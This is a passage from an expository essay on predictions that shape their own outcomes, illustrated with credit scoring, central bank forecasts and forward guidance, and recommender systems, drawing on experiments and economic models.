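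Losing a job raised the risk of default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point rate cut. The difference seems to come mainly from how much cash people lost. Losing 1,000 pesos over 18 months went with a rise in default of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, whether the cause was a job loss, a higher interest rate or a higher minimum payment. Higher repayments therefore cause default, as the loop requires, but the interest rate on this card changed people's finances too little to cause much of it. When the experiment began, cardholders owed an average of about 1,200 pesos and had monthly incomes of about 10,000. The same rate change on a large loan could have a bigger effect.

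If the effect were as small as the one in Mexico, 0.84 points, few borrowers would have two correct scores. A borrower has two only if their risk is below the lender's cut-off at the low rate and above it at the high rate. With a cut-off of 10%, an effect of four points would include everyone whose risk at the low rate is between 6% and 10%, but an effect of 0.84 points would include only those between 9.16% and 10%. With the smaller effect, 8.84% of the Westville borrowers would default while paying 20% interest. The lender would see that its score of 12% was too high, and after retraining it would charge them the low rate.

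Evidence from China is consistent with a modest effect. *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2021) studies an online lender that randomly offered about half of 11,000 approved applicants borrowing costs roughly 40% lower. An interest rate ten percentage points higher reduced the share who took the loan by 4.3 points and raised charge-offs, the debt that the lender gave up on, by about one point. Some of that increase may reflect who accepted the loans. If riskier people were more willing to accept high rates, the higher rate itself raised charge-offs by less. The increase was larger, though, among applicants with low credit ratings, whom a lender would normally charge the most.

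Other loan terms can also affect default. In the Mexican experiment, doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 points while the higher minimum applied, perhaps because people ran short of cash. It then lowered default by about one point in the following years, perhaps because they owed less. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports that a compulsory payment structure greatly reduced default on pawnshop loans. A lender that uses scores to set repayment schedules may therefore influence default even if it charges everyone the same rate.

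### Borrowers who see their scores

A low score may also prompt people to pay their bills, which would make its prediction self-defeating. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) tested how seeing a score affected more than 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. From June 2015, all the customers could see their FICO score on its website, along with two reasons for it. About 90% of them, chosen at random, also received a quarterly email telling them the score was available. The email didn't include the score.

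After a year, the emails had raised the share of customers who had looked at their score by about 8 percentage points. They had also reduced the share with a payment at least 30 days late by 0.7 percentage points, from 17.5% among customers who got no emails, and raised the average FICO score by 0.7 points, from 676. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, those who looked because of them became 9 percentage points less likely to pay late. That is a large effect, and it would be wrong to attribute it all to looking if the emails also worked as reminders to pay. Homonoff and colleagues found no sign that they did, but could not rule it out.

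The reduction in late payments was greatest after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the second year. It was concentrated among customers with initial scores between 600 and 638, the second-lowest tenth, whose late payments fell by 3.2 points. The lowest tenth improved much less, perhaps because more of them were already 90 days behind. In a survey that fewer than 1% of customers answered, customers who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, which may explain why they changed their behaviour.

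Everyone in this experiment who looked at their score saw their real one, so the experiment shows what happens when people learn their score, but not whether the same person would have paid more promptly after seeing a lower one. If a lender shows borrowers their low scores and also charges them more, the first may reduce default while the second increases it, and the lender's repayment records contain only the net result.

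Kehrenberg and colleagues raise a different concern, that people who know about a model will change their payment patterns or other characteristics to suit it, which makes the old correlations unreliable. At Sallie Mae, the change was at least partly a real improvement, because more people paid on time.

### Refused applicants

Interest rates leave a record that analysts can study, but refusals don't. Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A lender's records show when it approved someone who then defaulted, but not when it refused someone who would have repaid. Scores that are too optimistic therefore get corrected, while scores that are too pessimistic can last indefinitely.

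Lenders don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the default rate for all applicants can be very uncertain. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender, which issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. Of the loans issued, 8,644 (16%) ended in default. The default rate for all applicants would have been 2% if every rejected applicant had repaid, and 89% if every one had defaulted. The records can't narrow this range without further assumptions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of a lending model for applicants in general.

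An auditor can still compare approval rates between groups, because that requires no repayment records. But equal approval rates don't show that the lender refused the right people in either group.

It is unclear what counts as a wrongful refusal. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that come into existence only if the lender approves the loan. A lender could look up an applicant's debts elsewhere, but whether a refused applicant would have repaid is a counterfactual, and the answer may depend on the interest rate. If the highest acceptable risk is 10%, the borrower with two correct scores should be approved at 10% interest and refused at 20%.

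### Ways to learn about refusals

The cheapest remedy is to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, which lenders call reject inference. The simplest version assumes that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption fails if the lender refused people for reasons it did not record, such as a loan officer's suspicion of fraud. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), tests by Crook and Banasik in 2004 found that the assumption holds only under narrow conditions. The recorded characteristics of refused and accepted applicants may not be comparable either. LendingClub, for example, recorded the amount that rejected applicants requested, but for issued loans it recorded the amount after any reduction by its credit department.

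Reject inference can also become circular. Suppose a model estimates a 30% default risk for 1,000 refused applicants, and the lender fills in its records with 300 imaginary defaults and 700 imaginary repayments. The next model trained on those records will estimate a 30% risk for similar people, whatever their true risk. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites a recent finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with these methods can raise a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of target cases it detects, collapses. Accuracy can mislead because defaults are rare. At a German bank in the same paper, 169 of 4,000 accepted applicants defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would have been right about 96% of the applicants but missed every defaulter.

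Lending to a few refused applicants at random avoids the guesswork. A lender might, for example, make loans to 500 of 10,000 applicants with a predicted default risk of 30%. If the prediction is right, about 150 will default. If only 50 do, the true risk is about 10%, give or take 2.6 points, and the lender has been turning away good customers. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting the losses by setting a minimum credit score for these loans and controlling how often the lender makes them to people between that minimum and the usual cut-off. In its model, a lender that never experiments can end up with a cut-off that is too high, and so approve too few people from minority groups.

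This remedy needs fewer assumptions, but the trial loans must have the same terms the lender would offer other refused applicants. Loans at 20% interest don't show the risk of lending at 10%. The lender also learns nothing about people below the floor. A default harms the borrower as well as the lender, because it damages the borrower's access to credit.

Where people make the decisions, a lender can estimate the risk of some applicants who would often be refused by comparing strict and lenient loan officers. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 similar applications. The strict one approves 600, of whom 30 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 60 default. The lenient officer's 200 extra loans led to 30 extra defaults, so applicants whom only the strict officer would have refused have a default risk of about 15%. If the lender's model predicted a 30% risk for this group, its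 forecast was too high.

This comparison works only if applicants reach the officers more or less at random. The lenient officer must also approve everyone the strict one would have approved, and the two must not differ in other ways that affect repayment, such as the rates they charge or how often they phone late payers. The comparison can't show how many of the 200 applicants refused by both officers would have repaid.

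*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the general problem of decision-makers who know things about applicants that the records omit, in which case the data may support only a range of answers. Getting a single figure requires assuming, as with the weighted score for pupils, that the records omit nothing relevant and that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. A lender that replaces its officers with one automated cut-off removes both their hidden knowledge and the disagreements between them that made the comparison possible, and it then needs to add randomness of its own.

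### Citron and Pasquale's charge

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, make the best-known legal case against credit scoring. In a passage that *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes, they write that scores are "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate". They argue that calling someone a poor risk makes borrowing more expensive, which makes insolvency more likely, and that similar labels can make insurance more expensive or work harder to find. A system with these effects therefore needs a moral justification as well as a record of accuracy.

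The claim that credit scores cause defaults by raising interest rates is partly right. Higher rates did cause some defaults in Mexico, but they can't account for most of the difference between good and bad risks. On identical terms, 36% of the newest cardholders defaulted, compared with 18% of the oldest, while raising the interest rate from 15% to 45% increased the default rate by only 2.5 percentage points on average. Still, if ten million people paid interest rates ten percentage points higher because of their scores, an effect as large as Mexico's would mean about 84,000 additional defaults.

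The charge is more plausible for refusals, but there is less evidence about them. The experiments changed the price of one loan from one lender, whereas a low score can lead many lenders to refuse the same person. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that defaulting on the card made people 65 percentage points less likely to have a new loan a year later. In Mexico, loans from relatives, moneylenders and other informal sources cost an average of 291% a year, 86 percentage points more than bank loans, so people refused by banks may face a much larger price increase than any the experiment tested. But a refusal could also protect someone from taking on too much debt. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) allows for both possibilities, because a loan can lower the risk of default by providing cash or raise it by adding to the borrower's debt.

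Hiding bad records from lenders would stop them from acting on those records, but it may harm other borrowers. In February 2012 the Chilean Congress passed a law that deleted records of default. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* finds that people whose records improved borrowed more, but borrowing by non-defaulters fell by a larger amount, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Costs rose for poorer people with good records because lenders could no longer distinguish them from otherwise similar defaulters.

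Citron and Pasquale propose that regulators test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorise them. These safeguards would catch many ordinary errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. They would not help the borrowers of Westville, whose payment records confirm that their score of 12% is accurate. An explanation of which characteristics had raised their score wouldn't help either, because it wouldn't show that their risk would be 8% at a lower interest rate. To discover that, a regulator would have to require the lender to charge some of them, chosen at random, the lower rate of 10%, and count how many defaulted.

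## Central bank forecasts and guidance

Like a lender, a central bank sets an interest rate after making a forecast. A lender's higher rate makes the predicted default more likely, but a central bank raises its rate to prevent the inflation it predicts. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so people and companies spend less and prices rise more slowly. Publishing the forecast can also change the economy, because traders, employers and house buyers act on it. Binder and Sekkel (2023), who review forecasting at four central banks, describe the forecasts as both an input to policy and a tool for communication.

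Suppose a central bank with a 2% inflation target forecasts that inflation will be 4% in two years if its interest rate stays at 3%. It raises the rate to 5%, and two years later inflation is 2%. How much of the 2-point gap is forecast error depends on how much the increase lowered inflation. If each percentage point of the increase lowered inflation by one point, inflation would have been 4% at the old rate, and the forecast was right. If each point lowered inflation by only half a point, inflation would have been 3% at the old rate, and the forecast was one point too high.

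If inflation had instead been 4%, it would have matched the forecast only because the bank raised the rate. If each point on the rate lowers inflation by one point, inflation would have reached 6% without the increase, so the forecast was 2 points too low for the rate path the bank had assumed. Faust and Leeper (2005), in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, warn that an accurate forecast based on a rate path the bank did not follow could be evidence of a flawed forecasting process.

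### Forecasts that assume a rate path

Central banks have often published conditional forecasts like this one, assuming either that their interest rate would stay the same or that it would follow the path that financial markets expected. To evaluate such forecasts, Faust and Leeper split the error in two. In simplified form,

Forecast − outcome = c × (assumed rate − actual rate) + remaining error,

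where c is the change in inflation caused by adding one point to the interest rate. In the example, c is −1 and the gap between the rates is 3 − 5 = −2. Their product is 2, which is the whole difference between the forecast and the outcome. The full version adds up a separate effect for each quarter, because a rate change takes time to affect prices.

Analysts can estimate c from a series of past forecasts, but a simple comparison would mislead them. If oil prices jump after the forecast, inflation rises and the bank raises its rate in response, which makes it look as if higher rates cause inflation. Faust and Leeper therefore use the rates that markets expected when the bank made its forecast. Those expectations help predict how far the actual rate will depart from the assumed one, and they can't reflect an oil shock that nobody foresaw.

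Faust and Wright (2006) use this approach in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts* to test whether a central bank made good use of what it knew. If it did, nothing known at the time of the forecast should predict the remaining error. They applied the test to the US Federal Reserve's internal forecasts and the Bank of England's published ones. Both sets failed when they assumed that the banks and the markets expected the same interest rates, but the evidence of failure was weaker without that assumption. Faust and Wright caution that the test may miss substantial faults for a long time.

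At that time, the Bank of England published two forecasts in each report, one for an unchanged interest rate and one for the path that markets expected. The difference between them should reveal how strongly the Bank thought interest rates affected inflation. Faust and Leeper found that the implied effects varied widely and even changed sign. The forecasts for unchanged rates usually showed inflation returning to target, which would suggest that rates did not need to change, yet the Bank changed rates regularly.

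Faust and Leeper compare the public to passengers who ask a bus driver when they will arrive. The driver replies that the trip takes 48 hours at 60 miles per hour, or 40 hours on average at 80, with a 1% chance of a collision. This doesn't help passengers who don't know how fast the driver intends to go. Faust and Leeper want central banks to publish their own best forecast of the interest rate first, then their forecasts of inflation and output, and then forecasts for other rate paths.

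Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, began publishing its own rate forecasts in 2007. The Riksbank describes its earlier forecasts as difficult to evaluate because those made until 2005 assumed that rates would not change, and later ones assumed that rates would follow market expectations. The newer forecasts are easier to check. Nordström (2020), in *A forecast evaluation of the Riksbank's policy‐rate projections*, found that from 2007 to 2019 they were less accurate than a forecast inferred from market prices. Most of the difference in accuracy came from the years 2010 to 2014.

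Accuracy is an odd goal for a central bank's forecast of its own interest rate, because the bank can make the forecast come true by setting the rate it predicted, even if conditions change. If it forecasts a rate of 3% and inflation unexpectedly doubles, keeping the rate at 3% would make the forecast accurate but would be bad policy.

### Warnings that seem to predict nothing

A central bank that responds well to warning signs can make them look useless. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, shows this with a simple model:

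Inflation = s + u + e.

Suppose the gap between inflation and its target is s + u + e, where s is the pressure revealed by a warning sign such as commodity prices, u is the effect of the bank's policy, and e is everything unpredictable. If s is 2 and the bank does nothing, inflation will on average be 2 points above target. The best policy is u = −s, which offsets the pressure. The gap then equals e, which is uncorrelated with the warning sign.

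An analyst who looked only at the records might advise the bank to stop watching commodity prices. If it did, inflation would begin to follow them again. The correlation between a warning sign and inflation therefore depends on the bank's response as well as on how informative the sign is. If the bank offsets half the inflationary pressure, inflation rises by half a point for each point of pressure. If it offsets one and a half times the pressure, inflation falls by half a point for each point, and the warning sign appears to predict lower inflation.

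Woodford was responding to studies that tested whether commodity prices predicted American inflation. Several found that these prices added little to other information, but Federal Reserve officials had argued for using them and might already have been doing so. Woodford concludes that judging an indicator requires a model of how the economy works and how the central bank responds, which is much harder to agree on than a correlation.

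The same problem affects the bank's public record. If the bank raises rates after every warning and inflation stays at 2%, critics can call the warnings false alarms. But if the warnings had been baseless, the rate rises should have pushed inflation below target.

### Following other people's forecasts

A bank that doesn't trust its own forecasts might respond to those of private economists. Woodford shows why this can fail. Suppose a private forecaster knows that inflation will be 2 points above target if the bank does nothing, but the bank sees only the forecast. While the bank ignores forecasts, the forecaster predicts 2 points. The bank then starts lowering inflation by 1 point for each point in the forecast. A forecaster who understands this policy predicts 1 point, and the bank lowers inflation by 1 point. The forecast is correct, but inflation is still 1 point above target.

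But inflation is still 1 point above target, and each point in the forecast now represents 2 points of underlying pressure, so the bank should double its response. If it does, the forecaster will predict two-thirds of a point, and each forecast point will represent 3 points of pressure. The best response grows each time the bank adopts it. Each policy has a correct forecast, as Grunberg and Modigliani's argument would suggest, but no policy is the best response to the forecasts it produces.

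A very strong response would bring inflation close to target but make forecast errors dangerous. If the bank lowered inflation by 99 points for each point the forecast was above target, the correct forecast would be 0.02 points above target, but an error of 0.1 points would move inflation by 9.9 points. If forecasters instead believed that the bank would always succeed, they would predict 2% every time. Their forecasts would then contain no information about inflationary pressure, and the bank would not know when to act.

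Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, extend the argument to a fuller model of the economy. They show that strictly targeting private forecasts is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's expectations make the best use of their information and are consistent with the policy. Less strict policies based on forecasts may allow several such equilibria, so the same policy could lead to different outcomes. They accept that private forecasts may contain useful information, but conclude that the central bank also needs its own explicit model.

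In an earlier paper, Woodford explains how a policy can make a mistaken fear come true. In one example, the central bank supplies more money when interest rates rise, because it takes the rise as a sign that people want to hold more money. But rates can also rise because people expect inflation, and supplying more money then causes the inflation they expected. The bank can avoid this by responding to the difference between short-term and longer-term rates instead, but only if it does not respond too strongly.

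### When everyone relies on the same forecast

A central bank's forecast is public, so people can use it to guess what others will do. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argue that this can make a noisy public forecast harmful. In their model, people try to match the true state of the economy and also to match each other. Each person has a private estimate and sees the same public forecast. People give the public forecast a weight of

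α / [α + (1 − r)β],

where α is the precision of the public forecast, β is the precision of a private estimate, and r is how much people care about matching each other, from 0 to 1. Precision is one divided by the noise, and the noise is the average squared error.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 in each private estimate and 8 in the public forecast, so β is 1 and α is 1/8. People who cared only about the true state would give the public forecast a weight of 11%, and their average squared error would fall from 1 to 0.89. But if r is 0.75, they give it a weight of 33%, and the error rises to 1.33, which is higher than it would be without the forecast. Giving the forecast this much weight is still rational for each person, because each expects the others to rely on it too.

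Morris and Shin mention that Australia began publishing its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly because noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile. Publishing less often gives people older information but reduces the influence of small errors.

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the harmful case is unlikely. In the same model, making the public forecast more precise can do harm only if people care more about matching each other than about the true state, and the public forecast is more than eight times as noisy as a private estimate. A central bank devotes far more resources to studying the economy than any one person, so its forecast should be much less noisy than that. If the two are equally noisy and r, the weight people put on matching each other, is 0.75, publishing the forecast reduces the average squared error from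 1 to 0.68.

In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept Svensson's conclusions but point out that public and private estimates may share the same mistake. In their example, the bank can publish either its best estimate, which contains some of the mistake, or a noisier one that does not. If the shared mistake is twice as strong in the bank's information as in private estimates, publishing the best estimate gives an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the noisier one. If the mistake is equally strong in both, which Svensson considers more sensible, the best estimate gives an error of 0.20. The choice therefore depends on whether the bank is more prone than the public to the shared mistake, which the model can't determine.

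Morris and colleagues also worry that if a bank shapes people's expectations, market prices will later reflect the bank's own views. If traders expect 2% inflation because the bank forecast it, their agreement is not independent evidence that the forecast is right.

Svensson's argument assumes that the bank affects the economy only by publishing information. James and Lawler (2007) let the bank intervene in the economy as well and find that, in their model, disclosing its information is always undesirable. That result is too strong to apply directly to a real central bank, which also has to explain its decisions to the public.

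### Predictions and promises

A central bank's guidance about its future interest rate may be a prediction or a promise. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) calls guidance "Delphic", after the oracle at Delphi, if it forecasts the economy and the bank's likely actions. It calls guidance "Odyssean" if it commits the bank to a course of action, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

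When the interest rate is already close to zero and a central bank can't cut it much further, the bank can encourage people to spend now by promising to keep the rate low even after the economy recovers. But once the recovery arrives, the promise has already had its effect, and the bank will want to raise the rate to control inflation. If people foresee this, they won't believe the promise. The bank has no way to bind itself to the promise, so it has to rely on its reputation.

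In January 2012 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low until at least late 2014. Suppose the economy had recovered early and the Fed had raised its rate in 2013. If the guidance was a prediction, the error would have been in the economic forecast, and raising the rate may have been right. If it was a promise, the Fed would have broken it, however sensible the increase. If the economy had stayed as weak as forecast and the Fed had raised its rate anyway, even a prediction would have misled people about how the Fed makes decisions.

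The Fed kept its rate near zero until December 2015, but that doesn't show which kind of guidance it had given. A promise with stated conditions would be easier to check. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper and was then president of the Chicago Fed, proposed keeping the rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. Raising the rate with unemployment at 8% and expected inflation at 2% would clearly have broken that promise.

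People may treat even a central bank's promise about interest rates as a forecast of the economy. Campbell and colleagues studied changes in expected interest rates after Fed statements between 1994 and 2007. When the statements led markets to expect higher rates, professional forecasters lowered their forecasts of unemployment and raised their forecasts of inflation, although tighter policy should do the opposite. The forecasters apparently inferred that the Fed knew the economy was stronger than they had thought. Guidance that rates will stay low may therefore discourage spending if people take it as bad news about the economy.

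The Fed's guidance after the financial crisis had mixed results. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (2016), Campbell, Fisher and colleagues estimate that a fixed rule would have worked better in the first few years. But from late 2011, when the Fed had begun to include dates in its guidance, its promises appear to have increased economic activity and moved inflation closer to the target.

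### Australia's guidance about 2024

The Reserve Bank of Australia also named a date during the Covid-19 pandemic, and many borrowers took it for a promise. In March 2020 the bank began buying government bonds as needed to keep the yield on three-year bonds near a target. The bank's *Review of the Yield Target* describes this as insurance against very bad economic outcomes when the bank had little room to cut its main interest rate, the cash rate. The target implied a date because it made sense only if the cash rate would stay very low for about three years. In October 2020 the bank moved the target from a bond maturing in April 2023 to one maturing in April 2024.

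Throughout 2021, the bank and its governor, Philip Lowe, said they did not expect the conditions for a rate increase to be met "until 2024 at the earliest", according to AFR's *Lowe apologises for interest rate guidance* (2022). The conditions included faster wage growth and a tighter labour market. The guidance was therefore a conditional prediction, but it came with a memorable date and a bond target that looked like a commitment.

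The bank abandoned the bond target in November 2021. In *Today's Monetary Policy Decision* (2021), a speech explaining the change, Lowe said the board had originally thought an early increase very unlikely and that the balance of probabilities was now "a little different". Lowe still called it entirely plausible that the cash rate would not rise before April 2024. The rate rose in May 2022, six months after the speech. By late November 2022 the bank had increased it seven times, from 0.1% to 2.85%.

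Most Australian mortgages have variable rates, so the increases soon reached many borrowers. On a 30-year loan of A$500,000, monthly repayments are about A$1,980 at 2.5% interest and A$2,760 at 5.25%. Someone who relied on the guidance might have borrowed more than they could afford at the higher rate, or turned down a fixed-rate loan that would have protected them for a few years. Borrowers who did fix their rates faced the increase when the fixed period ended.

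The guidance may also have been wrong partly because people acted on it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* explains that the guidance was meant to strengthen the effect of the bank's other policies. If people borrowed and spent more because they expected rates to stay low, they brought forward the conditions for a rate increase. This probably explains only part of the error, since the pandemic and the war in Ukraine raised inflation in many countries.

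An early increase in the cash rate was consistent with the conditions in the Reserve Bank of Australia's guidance. The bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Meeting of the Reserve Bank Board* (2022) for November describe a tight labour market with very high job vacancies. Keeping the rate at 0.1% until 2024 would have made the date correct, but it would have been a serious policy mistake because Australian inflation reached 7.8% in late 2022. The bank's main errors were its economic forecast and the way it communicated the uncertainty, and it could have avoided the communication error even with the same forecast.

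The bank published its review of the guidance in November 2022. Kadib (2022), in *RBA revises approach to forward guidance on interest rates*, reports that the bank acknowledged "substantial communication challenges" and discussed the repeated use of "2024". Broker Daily adds that the bank blamed the difficulty of combining conditions with dates, particularly alongside a bond target. People could check for themselves whether a date had arrived, but they needed the bank's judgement to know whether wages had grown fast enough.

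Reuters' *Australia's top central banker apologises for past rate guidance* (2022) reports that on 28 November Lowe apologised before a Senate committee to people who had taken out mortgages because of the guidance. According to the NZ Herald, Lowe said that the guidance had been conditional but that "people did not hear the caveats", and called this "a failure on our part". SBS reports that he also thought the bank should have chosen different language. Lowe was accepting responsibility for how people had understood the guidance, which went further than his earlier defence that it had included caveats.

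A probability would have been harder to mistake for a promise. If the bank had put the chance of a rate increase before 2024 at 20%, for example, borrowers would have known to allow for one. The increase would not have proved that 20% was wrong, but the Brier score would have been 0.64. A series of such forecasts would have shown whether the bank was overconfident.

### Scenarios and rate projections

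The Bank of England also failed to foresee the surge in inflation, which reached 11.1% in Britain in October 2022. It asked Ben Bernanke, who co-wrote the 1997 paper and chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, to review its forecasting. In his report, published in April 2024, Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate but that other central banks and forecasters had made similar errors. He criticised outdated software and weaknesses in the Bank's main economic model, which left staff spending too much time on makeshift fixes.

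Bernanke also criticised the Bank's reliance on a central forecast that assumed interest rates would follow market expectations, which the Bank's policymakers might not share. Suppose markets expect a rate of 5%, and the Bank forecasts that inflation would then fall to 1.5%, below its 2% target. Traders can infer that the Bank thinks 5% is too high. Once they lower their expectations, the forecast assumes a rate that markets no longer expect.

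Bernanke's review recommended giving less emphasis to the central forecast and publishing alternative scenarios beside it. A scenario might show what would happen to inflation if energy prices rose sharply, and how the Bank would respond. This would help the public understand why rates might change, and help evaluators distinguish an unexpected energy shock from a poor response to it. Bernanke also recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, which show uncertainty as bands around the central forecast, but he did not recommend that the Bank publish its own interest rate forecast.

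The Bank has since adopted part of this approach. In May 2025 it published one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. In November 2025 it began including a statement from each policymaker in its meeting minutes, which makes it easier to see who expected what. Evaluators will never be able to test most of these forecasts, as with pandemic scenarios.

New Zealand's central bank began publishing its own forecast of its policy rate in 1997, and Norway's did so in 2005. The European Central Bank stopped giving guidance about future rates in July 2022 and said it would decide meeting by meeting. Its staff's inflation forecasts continued to assume the rate path that markets expected. The Riksbank's *Monetary Policy Report* (December 2025) presents openness as a way for outsiders to understand and evaluate the bank's actions.

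The Federal Reserve began publishing its policymakers' individual rate projections in January 2012, in a chart known as the dot plot. Each dot is the rate that one unnamed policymaker considers appropriate, so the middle dot is neither a promise nor a forecast that the committee has agreed on. The inflation projections published with the chart are also hard to score, because each policymaker's projection assumes the rate that he or she considers appropriate. Two policymakers may both project 2% inflation, one assuming a rate of 4% and the other a rate of 3%. If the rate turns out to be 4% and inflation 2%, the first was right, but the second may have been wrong, because inflation might have been higher with a rate of 3%.

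## Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts how interested each user will be in each item, and uses the predictions to choose what to show and in what order. Users of a video site, for example, rarely see the predictions that order their feeds. They can click only on what appears, and the site trains its next model on their clicks.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a feedback loop between a recommender system's predictions and users' behaviour at one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Each time a user asks for more videos, the system narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. It predicts how long the user would watch each one and whether the user would like or share it. It combines these predictions into a score for each video, using weights that reflect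 the platform's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. An average user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. The user's responses change the system's estimate of their tastes, which changes the next set of scores.

Suppose two videos are equally appealing, and 20% of users would click on either one at the top of the page, but only 10% lower down. The site wrongly predicts 20% for the first video and 10% for the second, so it puts the first at the top, and both predictions come true. The site would correct a prediction of 50% for the first video, because only 20% of users would click on it even at the top, but it can't detect an error when the video's position produces the predicted clicks.

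Now suppose a third video is just as appealing, but the site predicts 1% for it and never shows it. Nobody clicks on the video because nobody sees it, so the site has no record of its mistake, just as a lender has none when it refuses a good borrower.

### Correcting for position and exposure

A user has to see a video before clicking on it. If a site knows the probability eᵢ that user i saw a video, it can estimate the share of all users who would click on it if they saw it:

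Appeal = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ / eᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if user i clicked and 0 otherwise, and n counts all users, including those who never saw the video. This is the weighting used earlier for pupils who went without support.

Suppose 1,000 users open a page. They all look at the first video, and 200 click on it. Only 20% look as far as the fifth, and 60 click on it. Dividing each video's clicks by the probability that a user looks at it estimates how many clicks it would get if everyone looked. This gives 200/1 = 200 for the first video and 60/0.2 = 300 for the fifth, or click rates of 20% and 30%. The fifth video is therefore estimated to be more appealing, although the first received more than three times as many clicks.

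The formula also corrects for who received the video. If a site shows a football video mostly to football fans, the raw click rate overstates its appeal to users in general. The formula therefore gives a fan's click less weight than anyone else's.

A site can measure the effect of position by swapping items at random, as the Google Search experiment did. Position matters less on the Chinese platform because each video fills the screen and the user at least briefly considers it. The main problem there is exposure, because if the system sends only the highest-scoring videos, every other video has zero probability of being shown and the formula can't estimate its appeal.

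The site therefore has to show some low-scoring videos at random, much as a lender can lend to a few applicants it would normally refuse. Each trial displaces a video the user would probably have preferred, so a site has a reason to run few of them.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), all Netflix employees or contractors, estimated how much viewing Netflix's recommendations cause. They studied two million American users and about 7,000 titles. A user whom the system picks out for a title, and who receives the recommendation, is much more likely to watch it than an average user who does not. About 51% of the difference exists because the system picks people who were already more likely to watch. Another 7% is the effect that the recommendation would have on anyone, and the remaining 42% is its extra effect on the people the system picks.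 When a prediction that someone will watch a title comes true, this is therefore partly because the system identified that person's tastes and partly because it recommended the title.

These figures assume that, once the model accounts for users' recorded characteristics, the remaining variation in recommendations is unrelated to taste. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against an experiment that randomly varied the prominence of some categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would move between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. They estimate that recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce viewing by 12%, but they don't claim to know how much users benefit from the current system.

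### The sleep-reminder experiment

In 2022 the Chinese platform ran a randomized trial of a low-scoring kind of video, though the trial's stated aim was to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips reminding viewers that it was late. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus to the scores of these clips for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended once a user had received one clip, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the user received that day, or one of about 3,200 over the whole campaign.

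Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder clip, against 2% of the control group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18% higher. If the whole effect came from people who received a clip because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93%. That is a very large response to one clip of under 30 seconds, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

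Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, but in three of those weeks the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The reminders may have worked for users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign. Their late-night use fell by about 2%, a marginally significant result.

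Luo and colleagues explain the increase as "forced exploration". On their account, the system had underestimated some users' taste for celebrity videos and so rarely showed them any. The clips produced new evidence of that taste, and the system changed those users' feeds. In their model, revising a feed has a cost, so the system does it only if

ω × |θ − m| > Δ,

where θ is the user's real taste, m is the system's estimate, ω is the weight it gives to new evidence, and Δ is the smallest change worth making. Suppose the ideal share of celebrity videos for a user is 10%, the system's estimate is 2%, and Δ is one percentage point. Ordinary viewing contains few celebrity videos and gets a weight of 0.1, so the estimate would move by 0.8 points and the feed stays the same. If the response to the clip gets a weight of 0.5, the estimate moves by 4 points and the share rises to 6%.

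The feeds changed, and the changes persisted after the bonus ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group, anime 2.5% higher and celebrity entertainment 0.6% higher, while cars and books were about 2% lower. Categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain more.

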